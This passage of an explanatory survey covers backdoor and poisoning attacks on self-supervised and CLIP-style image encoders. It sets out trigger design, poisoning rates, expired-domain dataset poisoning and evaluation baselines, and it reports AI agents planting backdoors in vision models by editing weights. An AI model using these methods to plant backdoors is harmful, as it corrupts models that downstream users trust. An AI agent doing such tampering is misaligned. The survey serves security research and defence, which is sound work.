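# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised and contrastive image encoders

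## Image encoders trained without labels, and what a backdoor in one is

An image encoder is a neural network that takes an image and returns a fixed-length list of numbers, called its feature vector or embedding. Similar images get vectors that are close together. Someone who wants to sort traffic signs or tissue samples can therefore download an encoder, run some labelled images through it and train a small classifier on the vectors. This takes far less data and computing than training a vision model from scratch. Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have released encoders for this purpose. They trained many of them by self-supervised learning, which uses a task made from the data itself instead of human labels.

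A backdoor in an encoder is a fault that an attacker plants. When a chosen mark, the trigger, appears in an image, the encoder returns a vector close to those of a class the attacker picked, whatever else the image shows, and a classifier built on the encoder then predicts that class. The encoder processes images without the trigger as usual, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The research began in 2021 with two groups, each of which described its attack as the first. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, poisoned the unlabelled images that an encoder learns from. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, fine-tuned an already trained encoder to add the backdoor.

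### Training without labels

Most of these encoders learn by comparing feature vectors. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

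In contrastive learning, the training program makes two random views of each image. A view is a copy that the program has cropped at random and resized, and perhaps also flipped, blurred or turned grey. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. For a positive pair (i, j) the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

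where z_i is the vector for view i, the sum runs over every other view in the batch (the positive partner included), and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training adjusts the encoder to make the total loss small, which pulls positive pairs together and pushes negative pairs apart.

A batch of two images gives four views, so each view has one positive partner and two negatives. If the positive similarity is 0.8, both negative similarities are 0.2, and τ is 0.5, the numerator is exp(1.6), about 4.95. Each negative adds exp(0.4), about 1.49, so the denominator is about 7.94. The ratio is 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, about 1.10. Lowering the negative similarities to 0 while keeping the positive at 0.8 would reduce the loss to 0.34. With τ at 0.1, the original similarities give a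 loss of only 0.005, because the exponential magnifies the gap between 0.8 and 0.2.

No term in the formula depends on what an image shows. Any feature shared by two crops of one image but absent from the other images lowers the loss. In a photo of a dog, that feature might be the fur, but it might also be a small coloured square that someone has pasted onto the photo, and data poisoning exploits this possibility.

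Several training methods recur in the experiments. SimCLR, from Google, is the basic version of the scheme above; it passes the feature vectors through a small extra network, the projection head, and computes the loss on the output. MoCo, from Meta, uses a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce a queue of vectors from recent batches, and compares each view with them. BYOL drops the negatives and only pulls two views of an image together, so it is self-supervised but not strictly contrastive. Masked autoencoders hide part of each image and learn to reconstruct it, without using pairs of views.

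OpenAI's CLIP contrasts images with text. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on image-caption pairs, and the original version used 400 million of them. In a batch of N pairs, the N true pairings are positives and the N(N − 1) mismatched ones are negatives. Researchers classify CLIP as self-supervised learning because its captions, though written by people, were not written as labels for a fixed set of classes.

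### Classifiers that users build on an encoder

Researchers usually test an encoder with a linear probe, a single-layer linear classifier trained on the encoder's feature vectors while the encoder stays fixed. Saha and colleagues trained theirs on 1% or 10% of the labels in ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. Jia and colleagues instead used a small classifier with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons.

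With CLIP, a user can build a zero-shot classifier, which needs no further training. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a truck", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier then assigns an image to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's own. Other users fine-tune the encoder together with the classifier, which changes the weights that hold a backdoor.

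### The definition, and the bet it involves

In the standard backdoor attack on a classifier, the attacker pastes a mark on some training images and changes their labels to the target class. When an encoder is trained without labels, the attacker has no labels to change, and the encoder doesn't output classes.

Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the backdoored one, g a classifier that a user trains on the vectors from f′, and x ⊕ e an image x with the trigger e added. The attacker wants g(f′(x ⊕ e)) to equal the target class t for nearly every x. To avoid detection, the attacker also wants g(f′(x)) to be about as accurate as a classifier built on f. The user chooses g, the labelled data and the list of classes, and the attacker controls none of them. Because t is a class in the user's task and not in the encoder, the attacker can only move the vectors of triggered images to a region of feature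 space that they hope g will classify as t, such as "stop sign".

The attack thus depends partly on the attacker guessing how the encoder will be used. A backdoor aimed at stop signs has no predictable effect on a classifier that sorts birds, and even a traffic-sign classifier may draw its boundaries so that the attacker's region falls outside the target class. If the guess is right, the same backdoor works against every user whose classifier fits it.

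### Attacks that look similar

A trigger-like effect does not require a backdoor. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, did not modify the encoder. They searched for a single perturbation or patch that moves the feature vector of any image away from its normal position. They tested fourteen training methods. In one setting, with CIFAR10 (small images in ten classes) as both the attacker's data and the user's task, the perturbation misled downstream classifiers on between 57% and 94% of images. This attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed one faint perturbation against a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders and found that it also fools CLIP encoders outside the pool. A targeted variant steers images towards a text the attacker chooses.

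So a universal, targeted pattern can work on an encoder that nobody has tampered with, but an adversarial attacker has to search for a pattern that fools the encoder as it is. A backdoor attacker instead creates the weakness by changing the encoder or its training data, and can then use a mark as plain as a white square. In principle, a simple way to check whether the tampering mattered is to pass images with the same mark through a clean encoder. If the clean encoder errs just as often, the tampering did not make the mark more effective.

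*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) makes the boundary harder to draw, because it first optimises a trigger that already misleads simulated fine-tuned copies of the model, and only then trains the backdoor in. Comparison with a clean encoder matters much more for such a trigger than for a white square.

Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) aims to make downstream classifiers mislabel specific, unaltered images chosen in advance by the attacker, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It does this by adding composite images, designed around random cropping, to the unlabelled training data. The attacker controls the result only for the chosen images, whereas a backdoor covers any image to which the attacker can add the trigger, including future ones.

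The most similar attack is the latent backdoor, which Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Regula Sub-rosa*. It is hidden in a "teacher" classifier, trained with labels, that others download and adapt. The attacker first retrains the teacher on images of the target class and other images from a similar task. The attacker then computes a trigger that produces activations similar to the target class's at one of the inner layers, adjusts the weights to strengthen the match, and replaces the output layer to remove the target class from the model's outputs. The backdoor becomes active when a victim later adds that class and retrains the last layers.

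The latent attack already ties the trigger to features instead of labels, so the idea behind encoder backdoors is older than these encoders. In practice, though, the latent attack needs labelled images from both the target class and other classes of the downstream task, and it relies on the victim to freeze the layers that hold the trigger. Jia and colleagues extended it to self-supervised encoders and gave it the labelled data it needs, but still got lower success rates than with their own method, which needs no labelled dataset.

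### Two attackers, and what each must know

One kind of attacker tampers with the training data. Saha and colleagues describe somebody who posts doctored images on public websites and waits for a scraper to collect them. This attacker does not control training or need to know the network's architecture, optimiser or settings. The attacker does need enough images of the target class to doctor. The 2021 experiments used about 650, or 0.5% of the training set. Liu and colleagues assume much the same for their triggerless attack, including that the attacker does not know the loss function. Neither group thinks that inspecting the images would stop the attack. Saha and colleagues point to SEER, a model trained on a billion public Instagram images, and note that checking images by hand costs about as much as labelling them.

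The other kind works through the model. Jia and colleagues consider a dishonest provider, and also a third party who takes a clean encoder, alters it and uploads it again, for example to GitHub. Such an attacker needs

- the weights of a clean encoder,
- a shadow dataset, meaning unlabelled images to use during the fine-tuning,
- at least one reference image of the target class, which a web search can supply.

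The attacker never sees the user's data. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the attack only affects people who download encoders from an untrusted source. An attacker who poisons the training data can also affect people who use trusted sources, because an honest company can train on doctored images without noticing and then release the encoder under its own name.

In more recent work, the second attacker needs to know more but can plant a backdoor that is harder to remove. Jin and colleagues assume that the victim fine-tunes the whole model. For the backdoor to survive this, their attacker anticipates the type of task and collects a small labelled dataset for it, such as chest X-rays with pneumonia. They do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. The skill required, however, is falling. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal,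 2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, planted backdoors by editing as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights. They used no training data, and each backdoor cost under $30. The targets were complete vision-language models for tasks such as content moderation, not encoders that users build classifiers on, but the attacker's position is the same.

### Buying a piece of a web-scale dataset

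*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the first attacker could get images into a large dataset cheaply. Many image-caption datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on one has to download the images afresh. By then, some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

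In "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", Carlini et al. estimated the cost of buying expired domains that had hosted images in ten datasets. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same share of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was released during their study, and on its first day 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, they bought six domains for each one, answered every request with an error page and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and if those images made up at least half of its requests. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

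Someone who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions, which are stored in the published list. To test whether controlling the images is enough for an attack, Carlini and colleagues locally replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The model misclassified a particular image as intended in 60% of cases. When the goal was to get a particular image flagged as unsafe, the attack succeeded in over 90% of cases. As in PoisonedEncoder, the attacks targeted selected images and used no trigger, so the experiment is good evidence that images from bought domains reach the model and affect it, but only indirect evidence about backdoors.

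Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, where they pasted a patch only on images whose captions already named the target, which a domain buyer could do. They poisoned 0.07% of CC3M, a dataset of about three million image-caption pairs. The attack success rate was 95.0% when the image encoder was a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and 19.0% when it was a ViT-B-16 (a transformer). Carlini and colleagues calculated that $1,000 buys at least 0.08% of CC3M. That is more than the share poisoned in the test, but a real attacker would have to find enough images for sale with the right word in the caption, and would have to hope that the encoder's architecture was susceptible.

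Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares each download with a cryptographic hash of the original image. The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website resized them. The revised paper lists three datasets that appeared after its first version, none of which provides hashes. Links also keep breaking. When Huang and colleagues tried to download CC3M for their 2025 study, they could get only 2.3 million pairs.

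### Backdoored encoders in real use

A search in early December 2026 found no report of a deliberately backdoored image encoder discovered in circulation. Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of the data attack, namely domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, where the new owner was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign had attached a Windows trojan to language-model files and tampered with the templates that format a chat. A backdoor in an encoder is stored in its ordinary weights and needs no such attachment, so the scan provides little evidence for or against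 the presence of backdoored encoders on the site.

The closest thing to a real case is an accident. While testing a detector on CC3M, Huang and colleagues noticed 798 near-identical images of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These make up about 0.03% of the dataset, a larger share than a deliberate attack on CLIP needs. They suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger, so they used optimisation to recover a trigger pattern from each of two models. One was a CLIP model they had trained on CC3M, and the other was a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset, CC12M. When pasted onto ImageNet test images, the patterns had success rates of 92.38% and 98.92% in zero-shot classification.

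Those figures are not conclusive, because optimising a pattern until images match a chosen caption also produces adversarial patches for clean encoders. A cut-out from the cake photographs that had the same success rate would be stronger evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found a similar ambiguity in OpenAI's official CLIP, whose text encoder has backdoor-like features that nobody put there on purpose.

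### Measures, and why a success rate needs a baseline

Nearly every experiment measures clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the trigger. Experiments compare it between a classifier built on the clean encoder and one built on the backdoored encoder, because users may get suspicious if the second is noticeably worse. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class.

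A success rate means little by itself, because some triggered images are assigned to the target class even without a backdoor. They may belong to that class, the classifier may make a mistake, or the mark may confuse it. Jia and colleagues therefore report a baseline, the share of the same triggered images assigned to the target class when the classifier is built on the clean encoder. The table shows some of their results. GTSRB contains traffic signs in 43 classes, STL10 contains everyday objects and animals in ten classes, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers.

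| Encoder and classifier | Downstream task | Clean encoder (baseline) | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR10, multilayer | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR10, multilayer | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR10, multilayer | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| SimCLR on STL10, multilayer | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| CLIP, multilayer | SVHN | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 53.55% | 100.00% |

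The baseline is negligible for traffic signs but large for SVHN. With the CIFAR10-trained encoder, more than a third of the apparent success on SVHN was there before the attack. Jia and colleagues explain that SVHN is unbalanced and that their target, the digit one, is its most common class. This cannot explain the last row, where the target was the digit zero. A likelier reason there is that the zero-shot classifier hardly works. Its clean accuracy with the clean encoder is 11.73%, close to guessing among ten digits, and a classifier that poor may well assign the same digit to half of all images.

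Saha and colleagues handle the problem by counting false positives, which are images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. In one of their runs, with MoCo and the dog breed Rottweiler as the target, the triggered validation images produced 25 false positives with the clean encoder and 458 with the backdoored one. The increase is large relative to the clean count, but it amounts to only about 9% of the images that could have been misclassified as Rottweilers.

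Jin and colleagues add a stricter measure, the flip rate. Write h for the user's complete model (encoder plus classifier) and y_i for the true class of image x_i. Then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t,\ h(x_i)\neq t,\ h(x_i\oplus e)=t\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t\}}$$

An image counts toward the flip rate only if it does not belong to the target class and adding the trigger makes the model switch its prediction to that class. Suppose a test set has 500 images with a tumour and 500 without, the model classifies 90% of each group correctly, and the trigger has no effect. If "no tumour" is the target class, the ordinary success rate is still 50%, but the flip rate is zero.

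Something very similar happened in Jin and colleagues' experiments. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with only those two classes, the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues had an ordinary success rate of 57.02% with a ResNet-50 after fine-tuning, but a flip rate of 1.89%. In the same test, Jin and colleagues' own attack had an ordinary success rate of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%, so its effect was real but smaller than the ordinary success rate suggests.

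The clean-encoder baseline is still needed alongside the flip rate. The flip rate compares one model's outputs with and without the trigger, so a pattern that also fools clean encoders would get a high flip rate on a model that nobody had tampered with. Only passing the same triggered images through a clean encoder would reveal that.

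## Poisoned images and captions in which the trigger accompanies the target class

An attacker who adds unlabelled images to a training set has no labels to change but can choose which images carry the trigger. If a coloured square appears only on photographs of Rottweilers, an encoder may learn to treat the square as a feature of Rottweilers. Saha and colleagues based their attack, which later papers call SSL-Backdoor, on this idea. In datasets of image-caption pairs, the attacker can also write captions that name the target class, whatever the pictures show. In the published experiments, this method required poisoning a much smaller share of the data.

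### SSL-Backdoor step by step

Saha and colleagues took ten triggers from earlier work on backdoored classifiers. Each is a 4 × 4 grid of random colours, enlarged to 50 × 50 pixels.

1. The attacker picks a target class in ImageNet-100 and pastes one trigger at a random position on half of that class's training images. This makes about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the dataset.
2. The victim trains an encoder on the whole dataset in the ordinary way.
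3. A user trains a linear probe on the encoder's feature vectors, using 1% or 10% of the labels. The labelled images are clean, and they do not overlap with the ones the attacker altered.
4. The attacker pastes the trigger on an image of something else. If the attack works, the probe predicts the target class.

To measure the effect, Saha and colleagues pasted the trigger on all 5,000 validation images and counted false positives, repeating this for ten pairs of class and trigger. Three of the training methods, MoCo v2 (a revised MoCo), BYOL, and MSF, pull views together. MSF also pulls a view towards the nearest neighbours of its partner. Two older methods do not compare views. Jigsaw trains the encoder to work out the order of shuffled tiles, and RotNet trains it to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

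The table gives the average number of false positives on triggered images, with percentages of the validation set in brackets.

| Training method | Clean encoder, 1% of labels | Backdoored encoder, 1% of labels | Backdoored encoder, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 (9%) | 606 (12%) |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 (29%) | 1,872 (37%) |
| MSF | 13 | 830 (17%) | 1,491 (30%) |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 (1%) | 46 (1%) |
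| RotNet | 49 | 63 (1%) | 32 (1%) |

The backdoor did not reduce accuracy on clean images, which with MoCo v2 was 49.9% for the clean encoder and 50.1% for the backdoored one. Labelling more data improves the probe but does not protect against the attack. False positives rose for all three view-matching methods when the labelled set grew from 1% to 10%. Jigsaw and RotNet appear resistant, but few users would choose them because their probes had only about 20% clean accuracy with 1% of the labels.

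Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* that these false positives correspond to a success rate of "less than 10%". That figure fits the results for MoCo v2 with 1% of the labels, but not those for BYOL or MSF. They reran the attack with MoCo v2 and got a success rate of 5.5% when the user's task had the same hundred classes as the pre-training data, and 14.3% when it had a different hundred.

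Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported much higher success rates when they reran the attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. Poisoning 0.5% of ImageNet-100 in the same way, they got 50.9% for MoCo v2, 70.2% for BYOL, 51.2% for SimSiam (a simplified relative of BYOL) and 33.9% for SimCLR. They trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200 and normalised the feature vectors before fitting the probe. A more accurate probe does not explain the gap, because Saha and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, had tested MoCo v2 with a probe whose clean accuracy was also 68%. At 0.5% poisoning they counted 571 false positives on average, a little over 11%.

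The choice of target may explain part of it, because the results vary widely between class-trigger pairs. In the final version of the Saha experiments, MoCo v2 had 96 false positives with "pickup truck" as the target and 1,480 with "tabby cat". BYOL ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask", which is 74% of the validation set. Each class had its own trigger, so these runs cannot separate the effect of the class from that of the trigger.

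The attack partly succeeded in one run with MSF and Rottweiler as the target. Accuracy on the triggered images was 39% with the backdoored encoder, compared with 54% with the clean one, but false positives for Rottweiler were nearly unchanged, at 14 and 15 respectively. The poison had evidently moved the triggered images in feature space, and the probe then assigned them to some other class. With 10% of the labels, the number of false positives for Rottweiler rose to 382.

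The ranking of training methods also changes between datasets. Chen and colleagues found BYOL the most susceptible of their four self-supervised methods on ImageNet-100 but the least susceptible on CIFAR10, where the attack's success rate was 40.1% against BYOL and between 67% and 70% against the others. They also trained a supervised classifier on the same poisoned images. The attack's success rate against it was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than for any of the self-supervised methods, but 80.9% on CIFAR10, higher than for all of them. Training without labels therefore doesn't always make this kind of poisoning easier.

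### Why the encoder ties the trigger to the class

Saha and colleagues changed their explanation of how the attack works. In the earlier version of their paper, they attributed it to random cropping. Cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in only one of two views of a poisoned dog photo, and training the encoder to represent both views similarly would then teach it to associate the trigger with the dog.

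For the final version, they tested the cropping explanation directly. They altered MoCo v2 so that one view came from the poisoned image and the other from the clean original, so the trigger could appear in only one view. If the explanation were right, the attack should have worked at least as well as before, but the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, against 23 for a clean encoder. The attack might have weakened because training no longer encouraged the encoder to learn what the trigger looked like. To check this, they added another 0.5% of images from random classes with the trigger in both views, but the count remained low, at 47.

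One hypothesis is that the trigger works because its appearance is rigid. A dog looks different in two crops, but a coloured square looks nearly the same, so the encoder can easily match the crops by detecting the square. Since the square occurs with only one class, the encoder associates it with that class, and at test time the square outweighs whatever else the image shows.

This result fits the contrastive loss, because a feature that appears in only one view makes the two views harder to match, so training pushes the encoder to ignore it. However, both views in the experiment came from a photo of the dog, so the encoder could usually match them by the dog alone. The experiment therefore does not show that a trigger in one view is useless when the views have nothing else in common, which is the situation that CorruptEncoder, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, relies on.

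An untargeted version of the attack supports the idea that the trigger has to accompany a single class. Saha and colleagues pasted a trigger on 5% of the training images, about 6,500, chosen at random from all classes, hoping to lower accuracy in general. Although this attack used ten times as many poisoned images as the targeted one, average accuracy on triggered images was only 5 points lower than with a clean encoder. Most of that drop came from one of the five triggers, which lowered accuracy by 16 points, while another had no effect.

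### How many images the attack needs, and where its errors go

Saha and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for MoCo v2 between 0.05% and 1%. At 1%, where every image of the target class carries the trigger, the average was 1,683 false positives, or 34% of the validation set. Doubling the rate from 0.5% to 1% more than tripled the effect. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the backdoored encoder was almost indistinguishable from the clean one.

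They suggest that the number of poisoned images may matter more than the share, so a few hundred could be enough in a much larger dataset. Their test on the full ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, gives this limited support. They poisoned all images of Rottweilers, about as many images as in the 1% test but only 0.1% of the larger dataset. On the triggered validation images, the backdoored encoder produced 1,013 false positives and the clean one produced 52. With 50,000 validation images, the backdoored encoder's rate was 2%, far below 34%. The test covered only one class-trigger pair, and the probe was poor, with a clean accuracy of 30%.

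The count also misses part of the trigger's effect. The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds: Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. When classes are finely divided, the trigger can move an image to the right region of feature space without the model classifying it as the intended breed.

An attacker who only needs images to be misclassified as some kind of dog or cat can exploit this. Saha and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cat to jaguar, again 0.1% of ImageNet. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cat with 1,538. This attack produced more false positives in a single class than the one that targeted only Rottweilers.

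### Masked training

A masked autoencoder (MAE) does not pull two views together, so it should resist an attack that depends on matching views. Saha and colleagues' results seem to support this. With the usual 0.5% of images poisoned, they counted 82 false positives on average, compared with 13 for a clean MAE. But they fine-tuned the whole model on 1% of the labels instead of using a linear probe, because MAE performs badly with a linear probe when labels are scarce. They acknowledge that the fine-tuning could have weakened the backdoor.

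*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning weakens the attack on both MAE and MoCo-v3, a view-matching method, with the same type of network. A backdoored MAE had 98 false positives after fine-tuning on 1% of the labels and 40 after fine-tuning on a larger set. With linear probes, false positives instead increased with more labels. This may be because fine-tuning gradually overwrites the backdoor, while a linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged.

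Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, avoided the problem by keeping the encoder fixed. They trained MAE on twenty ImageNet classes with 4.5% of the images poisoned, nine times the rate in SSL-Backdoor. A single trigger per image had little effect. The success rate was 28.9% on STL10, compared with 15.1% for a clean encoder, and 53.0% on CIFAR10, compared with 50.2%.

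They attribute this to MAE hiding 75% of each training image, and often the trigger with it. When they pasted nine copies of the trigger on each poisoned image, the success rate rose to 97.7% on STL10 (baseline 17.5%) and 98.9% on CIFAR10 (baseline 57.0%). Masked training can therefore be backdoored even though it doesn't train the encoder to match views of an image. If the trigger survives the masking often enough, placing it only on images of one class can be sufficient.

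The trigger covers much of the image, however. Nine squares of 50 × 50 pixels take up about 45% of a 224 × 224 image if they do not overlap. The attack's success also varies with the trigger's colour, the dataset and the training method. White squares did worse than the baseline, and one of the coloured triggers had a success rate of 62.7% on STL10 but 0% on CIFAR10. With CAE, another masked method, even nine copies achieved only 15.7% on STL10, compared with a baseline of 12.5%.

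There is no comparable evidence for DINO, Meta's widely used family of encoders. DINO trains one copy of the network to match another copy's outputs on different views of an image, so it may well be susceptible. Chen and colleagues mention DINOv2 as an example of an encoder trained on web-scale data, but they did not test it.

### Captions that do the work of labels

In a dataset of image-caption pairs, the attacker does not need to put the trigger on pictures of the target class. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put it on arbitrary pictures and gave each one a caption about the target class. In symbols, the poisoned pairs are

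$$P=\{(x_i\oplus e,\;c_i)\;:\;c_i\in C\}$$

where x_i is any image, e is the trigger and C is a set of captions that mention the target. Suppose the target is "basketball". The attacker searches the dataset for captions containing that word and attaches them to triggered pictures of dogs, kitchens and beaches. Some of the captions will be a little off, such as one about a basketball hoop on a country house, but enough of them fit. CLIP training then pulls each triggered picture towards a basketball caption. The only thing the pictures have in common is the trigger, so the encoder has to use it.

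This attack is close to the standard one on a supervised classifier, but CLIP trains two encoders, so it can match a triggered picture with its caption in two ways. It can move the picture's vector, which is what the attacker wants, or move the caption's vector, which leaves the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis use many different captions because changing the vectors of hundreds of varied sentences is harder for the model than learning a single rule about the trigger.

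They tested the attack on CC3M, using an open-source version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The trigger was a checkerboard of 16 × 16 pixels, less than 1% of the image area. With 300 poisoned pairs among three million, or 0.01%, the success rate against zero-shot classifiers was about 50%. They trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, so the figure does not depend on a single run. SSL-Backdoor poisoned fifty times that share of its dataset, and its success rate against MoCo v2 was 9%. The comparison is rough because the datasets, networks and classifiers all differ, but it is plausible that the attack on CLIP is more effective. In SSL-Backdoor, the encoder can match two views of a Rottweiler by the dog and ignore the trigger, whereas here the trigger is the only part of the image that predicts the false caption.

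Targeting one particular image takes even fewer poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis paired one chosen picture with captions about a wrong class, and three such pairs in CC3M made 40% of the models misclassify it. In a set of 15 million pairs from the photo site Flickr, 15 poisoned pairs caused 20% of the models to misclassify their target.

The backdoor does not always affect every kind of downstream classifier. Carlini and Terzis found models whose zero-shot classifier was vulnerable while a linear probe on the same encoder was not, and they did not establish why. The poison may pull triggered images towards captions. This would affect a zero-shot classifier more, because it compares images with text, whereas a linear probe learns its boundaries from images alone. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the attack as making downstream classifiers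 link the trigger to the target label, but this does not always hold for linear probes.

### Scale and placement

Training 32 models for every setting would have been too expensive, so for further tests Carlini and Terzis used a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score. It expresses how much more similar two triggered images are to each other than two ordinary images:

$$z=\frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(u\oplus e),f'(v\oplus e)\big)-\mathrm{mean}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(u),f'(v)\big)}{\sigma}$$

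Here u and v are random images, f′ is the backdoored encoder and σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. (The paper's formula divides by the variance, but its results are in standard deviations.) At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, two triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for ordinary images, which gives a z-score of about 5. The z-score only measures how close triggered images are to each other. They could be clustered in the wrong part of the embedding space, as with MSF and the Rottweilers, so a high z-score is weaker evidence than a high success rate.

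By this measure, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect was about the same whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75, the effect stayed steady up to a million pairs and then declined. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models. If the pattern also holds for datasets the size of LAION-400M, an attacker needs to poison much less than 0.01% of the pairs. It may not hold, because the CLIP experiment stopped at three million pairs and the effect of 75 poisoned pairs had already declined by then.

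Larger image encoders were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters. With five million, its z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Even a 30-million-parameter model is small by current standards.

The best position for the trigger depends on how many pairs the attacker can poison. With 75 pairs, a trigger fixed in the top left corner had a z-score of 2.5, while one placed at random had a score near zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement was much more effective, and it also lets the trigger work wherever it appears in a test image. A 2 × 2 pixel trigger failed, a 4 × 4 trigger had some effect, and triggers larger than 16 × 16 brought no clear gain.

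The attacker must control the captions, which a buyer of expired domains cannot do, so the attack is open mainly to people who post pictures with their own captions before anyone compiles the dataset. Carlini and Terzis argue that removing duplicates would not stop them, because faint noise in the image or a few changed words in the caption are enough to evade a filter for exact copies. The attack may also be weak for rare targets. Zhang and colleagues report that their own method outperforms it, especially when few pairs in the dataset involve the target class.

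### CLIP-style models in 2025 and 2026

In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how much false captions add to the attack. They trained CLIP from scratch on 50,000 pairs from CC3M, 250 of which were poisoned (0.5% of the data, although the paper gives 0.05%). The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when the poisoned images showed the target class and had true captions, and 100% of the time when the images were unrelated and only the captions named the target. False captions therefore help, but the attack can work without them, which matters for the domain buyer.

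The attack also works on transformers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a released CLIP transformer on pairs poisoned with false captions and got a success rate of 100%. They got 99.0% with SigLIP, a similar model from Google. A transformer trained from scratch reached 93.1%, even though its clean accuracy was only 16.2%. They do not report a clean-encoder baseline for these three models, but a clean model choosing among 1,000 classes is unlikely to pick the target nearly every time.

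*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reverses the roles of image and text. The attacker pairs pictures of the target class with captions that describe other things, and appends a trigger phrase to each caption. After training, any search query that contains the phrase should return pictures of the target class. The attacker draws the captions from many categories so that they share only the phrase, which keeps the model from learning an accidental link between other text and the pictures. The backdoor affects image search, but the trigger phrase would have no effect on a linear probe, which never uses text.

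*BadCLIP++* (2026) adds triggers to images, captions or both, but it is not a data-poisoning attack in this sense because it assumes that the attacker fully controls training and then publishes the model. Its results therefore apply to a dishonest provider and do not show what someone who can only post pictures and captions online could achieve.

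## Poisoned images arranged so that random crops separate trigger and object

An attacker who can supply images but not false captions can get a similar effect from random cropping. If a poisoned image has an object of the target class on one side and the trigger on the other, training will sometimes take one view from each side and pull their feature vectors together. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in CorruptEncoder, an attack they released in 2022 and published in final form at the CVPR conference in 2024. CorruptEncoder works with three pictures of the target class, compared with the roughly 650 used in SSL-Backdoor.

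### Joined pictures

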